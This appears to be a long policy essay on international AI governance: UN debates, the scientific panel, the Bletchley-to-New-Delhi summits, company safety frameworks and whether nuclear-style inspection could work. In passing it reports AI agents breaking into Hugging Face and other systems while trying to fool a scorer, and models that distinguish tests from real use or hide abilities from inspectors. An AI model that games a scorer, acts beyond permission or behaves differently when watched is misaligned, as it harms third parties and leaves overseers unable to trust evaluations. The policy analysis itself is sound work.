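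In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres (2023) supported calls from some states for a new UN body on AI. He named three possible models without choosing between them: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He also said AI would be hard to govern because the public could already use powerful models, people could move AI tools around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

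Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone. A system that helps a biologist understand a disease can also help someone build a biological weapon, and people keep using models in ways their developers did not foresee. Clark therefore wanted reliable ways to evaluate models, so that governments could hold companies to account.

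Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that current AI systems process information without understanding it and so cannot be trusted to help people make decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the United Nations' summary of the meeting, he also thought that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction because people have not learned to protect themselves from a machine that exploits their weaknesses.

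China, the United States and Russia disagreed about what the UN should do. Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, wanted the UN to have a central role in setting guiding principles, and warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse". The American deputy ambassador, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, supported cooperation on threats to human rights and said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people. Russia's Dmitry Polyansky questioned whether the Security Council should discuss AI at all, according to *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), a Reuters report. He preferred expert discussions in specialised bodies, which he said could take several years.

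Several smaller countries were mainly worried about weapons. Ecuador rejected the militarisation of AI, and Ghana warned against building it into autonomous weapons. Guterres asked states to finish negotiations by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that choose their targets without human control, but they have not done so. In November 2026 the UN postponed its discussion of AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

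### The agreements of 2024

Guterres announced at the 2023 meeting that he was setting up an advisory body to study options for global governance. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and they published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven AI initiatives they examined outside the UN. They made nonbinding proposals for a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. They thought states might need an agency with inspection powers if the risks became more serious, but did not propose one.

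By then the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions. The United States drafted the first, and member states adopted it by consensus on 21 March 2024. It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and it put people and international law at the centre of how AI is designed and used, according to China News Service's *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. It encouraged governments to write their own safeguards but did not define a dangerous model or require anyone to test one.

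China drafted the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted that July, also without a vote. In it, the Assembly asked richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI, and 140 countries supported the resolution, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Each donor could decide how much help to give and what kind. The United States and China could each get nearly universal support for a text that created no duties. Both texts also left out military AI, which made agreement easier.

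In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, at a UN summit in New York. They accepted two of the advisory body's main proposals, committing to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the size, membership and powers of both to later negotiations. Costa Rica and Spain led those negotiations, according to a statement by the Nordic countries published on Sweden Abroad.

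### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly settled those details in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Every year they must summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The summary must be relevant to policy but not tell governments which policy to choose. Military AI is outside their remit. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

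The panel assesses research others have done. It cannot require a company to provide a model, and it has no laboratory like AISI's for testing one. These limits matter most for internal models, because much of the evidence about them never leaves the company.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting at which governments exchange experience with companies, researchers and campaigners. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The Assembly's terms called for it to end with a summary by its co-chairs, and it could not adopt rules. The second is due in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to look for non-binding "common understandings" among governments.

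The panel published its first brief on a particular subject on 21 September 2026, more than three years after Guterres's speech to the Council. In that time, companies went from releasing chatbots to running swarms of agents. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the brief dealt with AI safety and the loss of human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the panel described current safeguards as "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, whose access to their evidence depends on whether they accept.

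### The Council meeting of September 2026

The Council had returned to AI in December 2024, when the United States called a meeting, and again in September 2025. Its meeting of 23 September 2026, which France initiated, attracted far more attention. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

Altman said that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions that people no longer understood or controlled. He argued that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions if AI was to be democratic, and that accountable governments should help make them, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

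Amodei made three more specific proposals, which ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reproduces in French. He proposed that states first agree on narrow measures that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. They should then build evaluation and verification systems that keep pace with AI development, so that each state can see what frontier models can do and check that the others are keeping their commitments. Third, he proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

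Verification is the hardest part. Amodei was now asking governments to accept checks by other governments, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had asked them to evaluate companies.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for global governance of AI, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, supported stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

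Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator, as he had a year earlier. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and institutions, and international cooperation to focus on sharing best practice. Fu said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He did not name the United States, but CNews assumes he meant it.

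American policy had changed more than Chinese policy since 2023. China wanted a central role for the UN at both meetings, while the United States went from leading the Assembly's first resolution on AI to voting against the appointment of the scientists who were to study it. Because the United States has a veto, the Council could not have adopted binding rules in September over its objection, even if the other 14 members had wanted them.

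### The leaders' call for control of frontier models

Two days before the Council met, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list includes European leaders such as Friedrich Merz of Germany and Pedro Sánchez of Spain, as well as the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

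The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

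The first request is problematic because a company cannot make a test mandatory for itself, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring one. The third request is also cautious. The appeal does not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a compulsory testing system, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

A threshold could be the point at which a model can break into well-defended computers without help, or improve its successors without human researchers. When a model reached it, the institution would convene governments to decide what to do. This arrangement would have filled a gap in the summer of 2026, when governments learned of the break-ins from company announcements. However, someone would first have to measure the ability and report the result, and the appeal leaves open whether that would be the company,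 a national institute or the new body.

None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) signed at the launch, and neither did India. ChannelNews suggests that some of the absentees may have wanted to lead their own initiative. That explanation fits Britain, which preferred to work through the G20, and France, which launched a separate Paris Call two months later, but not the United States, because Trump had rejected any international scheme for governing AI.

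Most of the signatories lead countries that would be exposed to the risk. These countries have users, hospitals and government websites to protect, but few of the companies whose models the signatories want tested. Other leaders can still sign the appeal.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's calls but thought they were too weak. He wanted every country to license frontier systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement. Countries could require licences and bar companies from their own markets without waiting for a treaty. A halt would work only if the United States and China joined, because the leading companies do most of this work there.

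### The case for an institution, and the American case against it

Supporters point out that harm from AI crosses borders, but the duty to prevent it is only national. Australia's government, for instance, had no right to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare breach. A shared system for reporting incidents could have alerted Australia sooner and warned other countries whose sites the company's agents visited.

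They also argue that countries and companies may cut corners if each fears that its rivals will. Guterres warned against such a "race to the bottom on AI safety" shortly before the Assembly's debate, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A government might accept limits on its own companies if it could confirm that other governments had done the same, so verification is central to the case. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures argued similarly when they asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They wanted a list of prohibitions, robust verification and an independent body to oversee both. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* objected that they had left the difficult details to governments.

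A third argument is that few countries can afford to hire people who could otherwise work at a frontier company, but a common institution could test a model once and share the result with all its members.

The United States objects partly to giving international organisations responsibility for AI. Kratsios opposed this at the September meeting, preferring national institutions that governments control. An international body would also include rivals, which might use it to slow American companies or learn their secrets while the United States was ahead. Trump told the Assembly that his country was far ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there.

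Parts of this case are persuasive. The UN took 11 months to agree on the terms of a panel that cannot inspect anything, so it would probably struggle to update technical rules as fast as AI develops. Inspections could also expose trade secrets, since an inspector who can examine a model's weights might be able to copy them. But Kratsios's alternative works best for countries that already have frontier companies. Australia could build an excellent institute and still have no way to examine a San Francisco company's internal model. Even in the United States, the renamed safety institute cannot demand access to a model.

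### Would nuclear inspection work for AI?

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The nuclear agency's inspectors rely on accounts. A state declares how much nuclear material it has at each site, and inspectors measure what is there, install cameras and seals, and take samples to look for activity that the state has not declared. For each site they can calculate:

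missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and sends away 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is about the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Measurements contain errors, so a small difference doesn't prove theft, but the inspectors know what they are looking for.

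This accounting fails for a model's weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing at the year-end count. Guterres had made the same point in 2023 when he said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world with very little trace. Theft is hardly a concern for open-weight models, because the developer has made copies available to everyone.

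Chips are a much closer equivalent to plutonium. They are expensive physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and compare the number with sales records, but they would then need to find out what the chips were computing.

| What inspectors could examine | What they could learn | What they might miss |
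|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | How much computing power a company has | Whether it is training a model or answering customers |
| Training records | The size and purpose of a training run | Work that the company leaves out of the records |
| Model weights | Whether the company stores them securely | Copies elsewhere |
| A model's abilities | Whether it crosses a threshold in tests | Abilities that it hides, or gains later from new tools |
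| Incident logs and safety procedures | Whether the company follows its own rules | Incidents that the company has not noticed |

The attack on Hugging Face showed that the last two gaps are real. The agents that carried it out were trying to fool a scorer, and an inspector who visited OpenAI on 15 July with access only to what the company knew then would have found nothing about the attack.

A capability threshold is also harder to define than a fixed weight of plutonium, such as eight kilograms, because a model's score depends on the test, the tools it has and how hard the testers try. A company and an inspector could honestly disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Governments would need to agree on the tests as well as the threshold, and revise both often.

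The politics of inspection would also be different. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate disarmament. The five states recognised by the treaty as nuclear powers have no such duty, and allow inspections only at sites they choose to offer. The same five hold vetoes in the Security Council. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries with no frontier models and exempt most of those that have them.

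To be useful, a new institution would have to begin with the United States and China. An American president would need to support a treaty and get the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump rejects the idea, and the Democrats will not have two-thirds of the seats. A president can sometimes make an international agreement without the Senate, but that would also require the president's support. China has asked for a stronger role for the UN, but it did not sign the leaders' appeal. Fu's reported proposals in September did not include foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

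Agreement would not guarantee compliance either. When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its obligations, its board can report the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can again use its veto. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The nuclear example still gives supporters some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they negotiated the treaty, but they agreed because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China might also want to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, which is why Amodei's plan to start with a narrow ban makes sense. A body that only set standards and collected incident reports could begin without either country. The signatories could share what they learned and apply common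 requirements in their own markets, but the body could not verify what an unwilling company was doing in California or Hangzhou.

### What the UN has done since September

In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked member states there to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said that power was moving from governments to a few companies and people, and that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not equipped to deal with this. He asked only for talks, so no state took on an obligation at Bridgetown.

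France's Paris Call, which states and companies signed outside the UN, contains more specific promises. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that went wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when it launched. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles to access markets.

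The Council held another debate on 24 November, convened by Latvia, on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported that India asked for human judgement to remain central in the use of weapons and warned that terrorists could misuse AI. A Microsoft executive told members that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered software flaw into a working attack.

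That week, a vote in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, ended the consensus of 2024. Russia had proposed a resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors. It affirmed the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI and warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), or 42 according to Russian reports.

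China, India and Brazil voted in favour. Norway, which had launched the leaders' appeal two months earlier, voted against, as did Canada and Australia, which had signed it, though this does not mean that they had turned against the panel. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using such arguments to put off important decisions.

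The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December. If it passes, it will still be a recommendation. Zambia, which abstained, was concerned that nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the 2027 Dialogue.

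## The international AI summits: what was signed and what was done

Governments have also held four AI summits outside the United Nations since 2023, and invited AI companies to each. None of the agreed texts is legally binding, but companies made two promises that outsiders can at least partly check. At Bletchley Park in 2023 they agreed to let governments test their models before release, and in Seoul in 2024 they promised to publish the conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

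### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union sent representatives to an AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, invited China despite objections from within his party. China sent a deputy science minister, and Kamala Harris represented the United States.

All 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together but left each country to regulate in its own way. The declaration did not define a dangerous model. Its main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

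On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments and the EU, without China, agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft that states should have a role in testing new models before and after release. Britain recorded the agreement in a chair's statement, which nobody signed. The statement did not list the models, set a deadline or specify how much access testers would get.

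That vagueness soon caused a dispute. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not let AISI test their models before release. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

The House of Commons science committee took up the report in May and asked ministers to list the models AISI had tested before release, any changes the developers had made as a result, and any they had refused to make. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* notes that the committee referred to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley, so even the MPs investigating the promise were unsure exactly what the companies had agreed to. The magazine asked the science department whether AISI had tested all the models it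 had been promised and got no response.

Access improved later. AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release that year, and by September 2026 it had voluntary agreements for such access with the major AI companies, according to CP24's *King Charles to host AI leaders after dire warnings from researchers* (2026). The companies seem to have kept much of the Bletchley promise, but late. Outsiders can't tell from AISI's announced tests how many models the companies never showed it.

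### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and adopted the Seoul Declaration, which set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Ministers met in person the next day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement. China took part in that meeting but did not sign.

The ministers went further than anyone had at Bletchley by agreeing to work out together the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. One example was a model that could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, but the text that governments adopted in Paris nine months later contained no common thresholds.

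Companies made the more lasting commitments. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original sixteen included the large American developers, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

A framework, also called a frontier safety policy, works in four steps:

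1. The company sets a threshold for each severe risk. For cyber attacks, it might be a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help.
2. It tests its models against the threshold, before release and, where appropriate, during training.
3. If a model comes close, the company adds protections, such as tighter security for the weights or limits on who can use the model.
4. If the protections cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company does not develop or deploy the model.

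The last step is stronger than anything in the White House pledges of July 2023, which did not connect a bad test result to any decision. It can also apply during training, so it can cover a model that the company never releases. But each company carries out all four steps itself, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have kept the promise.

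Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists. Of the twelve developers on METR's list of published frameworks, ten are among the 16 original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later. The six original signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some of them no longer compete at the frontier, but the promise still applied to them. The published frameworks also varied in quality. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models, and finished it six months late.

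The best-known complaint that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerns Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by AISI.

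Both sides can cite the Seoul text. Signatories promised to be open about how they apply their frameworks and to explain whether governments or other outsiders take part in assessing risks. But the text sets no deadline for reporting on a new model, and it lets companies withhold some commercially sensitive information, so Google may have kept to the wording. The parliamentarians have the better argument about the text's purpose, because people had used the model for weeks before they could read about its risks.

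Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models. He also said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Computer Weekly reported.

### Paris, February 2025

France invited far more countries to its meeting, the AI Action Summit, which it co-chaired with India in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants came from over 100 countries. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It dealt mainly with access for poorer countries, jobs, competition and AI's energy use, and safety became one aim among many. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

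The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A British government spokesperson, by contrast, said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cyber security in Paris, and denied that it was following the United States.

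Britain's stated objection is fair, since the text contains little on security. It is less convincing as the whole explanation, because Britain had accepted vague language before, including at Bletchley, and was trying at the time to stay close to the new American administration.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The Hans India's *India AI summit* (2026) reports that more than 110 countries and 30 international bodies took part, with about 20 national leaders and almost 45 ministers attending. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the meeting that power over AI needed "guardrails and constraints".

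The final declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits through skills, cheaper access, science and economic growth. Nearly 90 countries and organisations supported it, including the United States, Britain and China. Its main safety measure was a shared collection of tools and tests. The declaration was voluntary, so the American government could sign it while still rejecting global governance of AI.

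Companies made new promises in New Delhi, but on different subjects. They agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages, but neither promise requires them to hold back a dangerous model. Both are useful, and the language testing is especially useful in India, where a safeguard that works only in English would leave many users unprotected.

| Summit | Took part | Supported the main text | Main subject |
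|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All of them | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU at the leaders' session; more at the ministers' meeting | All those at the leaders' session | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 100 countries | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Access, jobs, competition and energy |
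| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 110 countries | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and UK | Development and access |

The change of subject has a reasonable explanation besides lobbying by companies. Most of the countries that came to Paris and New Delhi have no frontier developer, and many of their governments worry more immediately about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. The drawback was that governments asked less of the few companies that build the most capable models at these larger summits than they had at the earlier, smaller ones.

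### The scientific report and the network of institutes

The Bletchley governments commissioned a review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version before Seoul, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports draw on about 100 experts, and some 30 countries nominated advisers. They give governments without their own testers a common account of what models can do and how well safeguards work, but do not recommend particular policies. The second edition warned that models were increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use. That weakens the Bletchley promise even when a company keeps it, because a model may behave better when AISI tests it than when customers use it.

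The other lasting result is a network of national testing institutes. Countries agreed in Seoul to create it, and ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Their researchers have tested the same models together to find out why results differ between laboratories and languages. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation". The network cannot require a company to provide a model, and China is not a member.

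### The meetings of autumn 2026

King Charles hosted AI executives at Dumfries House, an estate in East Ayrshire, on 17 September 2026. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia was among the guests. The organisers had also expected Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

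The result was the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December after eleven weeks of confidential discussions. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for "prudence at the frontier", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that they also call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are much harder to check than the Seoul commitments, because nobody can measure prudence without first agreeing what a company should refrain from doing.

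The United States and China made a more practical agreement. Their trade negotiators discussed AI in New York in September, in what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

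Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US and China would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government could then quickly warn the other about an incident involving its own country's models. But as of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

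A government also can't pass on information it doesn't have. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. If those agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, American officials would have had nothing to report for almost two weeks. The channel will be useful only if domestic rules make companies look for such incidents and report them.

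American and Chinese officials have held at least one round of the dialogue, if the September talks in New York count. They set the next meeting for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but whether it took place is unconfirmed. The precedent is discouraging, because officials from the two countries also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, and no regular series followed.

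Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would significantly limit autonomous weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government had included it in a written statement. In his published remarks, Xi called more generally for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips.

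EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had called for the discussion because AI was developing so quickly, and incidents with AI agents that summer had added to the alarm, according to Dunya News' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton briefed the leaders on the risks, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, urged them to invest more.

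Most of the reported results concerned investment. The European Commission planned to mobilise about €30 billion for seven large computing centres, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion to achieve technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported that the leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 and to make its effects on society the main theme of a Social Summit later that year. They could postpone new safety rules more easily than Britain could, because the EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

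### Do summits prepare the way for rules?

Supporters of the summits argue that governments cannot write good rules until they agree on what the dangers are and how to measure them. The record supports them. Before Bletchley, no government had a dedicated institute for testing frontier models, and a year later there was an international network of them. Safety frameworks also became a legal requirement in some places. California law, for example, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies such as Anthropic had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the summit led more companies to adopt them and gave legislators examples to copy.

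Critics reply that a summit lets ministers look active without passing a law, and Britain is their best example. In February 2024, three months after Bletchley, its government conceded that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models. Britain has hosted or co-hosted two summits but still has no law that lets AISI require a developer to provide a model. In December 2026 ministers were again prioritising an international agreement over dedicated domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

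The argument for agreeing on international standards before passing national laws is that a British law can do little about work inside a laboratory in California, and that companies would find it easier to follow one set of standards than twenty. But the summits have not produced such standards in three years, and the attempt to agree on common thresholds after Seoul failed. Governments can also legislate while they negotiate. California passed its law without waiting for an international agreement, and the law has not prevented anyone from negotiating one.

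Summits therefore seem to help most when someone can turn their results into law, and to delay rules when ministers use the next meeting as a reason to wait. The next summit is the G20 leaders' meeting in Miami in mid-December, where Andy Burnham takes over the group's presidency. Few people know what form his Manchester Compact will take, and he is likely to begin with private talks rather than press for it in Miami, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

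## Which companies, models and harms does each response cover?

The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Companies | Models | Harms | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | 7 signatories at first, later 16 | For most promises, only models stronger than the frontier of July 2023 (for later signatories, each company's own best) | Weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias, loss of privacy | Mainly public release, plus theft of unreleased weights |
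| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 signatories | "Frontier models", with no definition | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack without permission | Training and deployment |
| China's Interim Measures | Anyone serving the public in mainland China | Any that generate text, images, audio or video | Mostly political content, discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy | Before launch and in use; research and internal use are exempt |
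| United Kingdom at present | Developers that agree to AISI's tests | The most capable models those developers offer | Weapons, cyber attacks, other serious crime, loss of control | Mainly before release |
| UN resolutions and compact | None directly, as they address states | All civilian AI | Threats to rights and safety, unequal access | The whole life cycle, as a recommendation |

China's rules apply to the provider of any service that the public in mainland China can use, however small the company or weak the model. The American and British efforts concentrate on the few companies that build the strongest models. A small firm's question-and-answer program inside WeChat therefore comes under the Chinese rules but not the White House accord, while a leading company's prototype that never leaves the laboratory comes under the accord but not the Chinese rules.

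Each choice suits the harms that government had in mind. A political rumour does harm when many people read it, so Chinese officials check services at the point of public access. A model that can break into computers is dangerous wherever it runs, which is a reason to start with the laboratory that develops it.

The American and British responses also cover fewer harms than they once did. The companies' 2023 promises covered bias and privacy, but the accord mentions neither, and AISI stopped focusing on bias in 2025. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) begins with deepfake fraud and "nudification" tools, but the action it announces concerns cyber defence and autonomous agents.

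### What each design leaves out

Ee and O'Brien noticed that in their 2023 pledges the companies promised to label AI-generated sound and images but apparently not text, so the promise did not cover written disinformation. The companies also did not say which version of a model outside experts would test. The experts could therefore test an early version, which the developer could train further before release.

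The accord begins with a principle for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to the text in The Western Journal, but it commits only the six companies that signed. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers also train their own models but are not among the six, and a start-up could begin training one next year. Trump asked officials the same day to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, or by 28 November, according to Business Standard. A definition would not settle which companies the accord should cover, because official documents now use "super intelligence" for the whole field.

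The Measures apply to Chinese providers whether they offer a public service through an app or a programming interface. Article 22, in AGORA's translation, counts both as providing a service. The rules are much weaker on hacking and weapons, which the required tests leave out.

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but their access to closed models still depends on others. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October that AISI had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which implies it had lost access for a time. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the government's October plans put no obligation on AI developers, and that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. A week later ministers tabled their clause on agents, which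 only partly addresses her objection because officials could use it only after an incident.

The UN texts cover the broadest subject matter but have the least reach. They recommend care at every stage of a civilian AI system's life but impose no duties on companies.

### An agent that escapes an internal test

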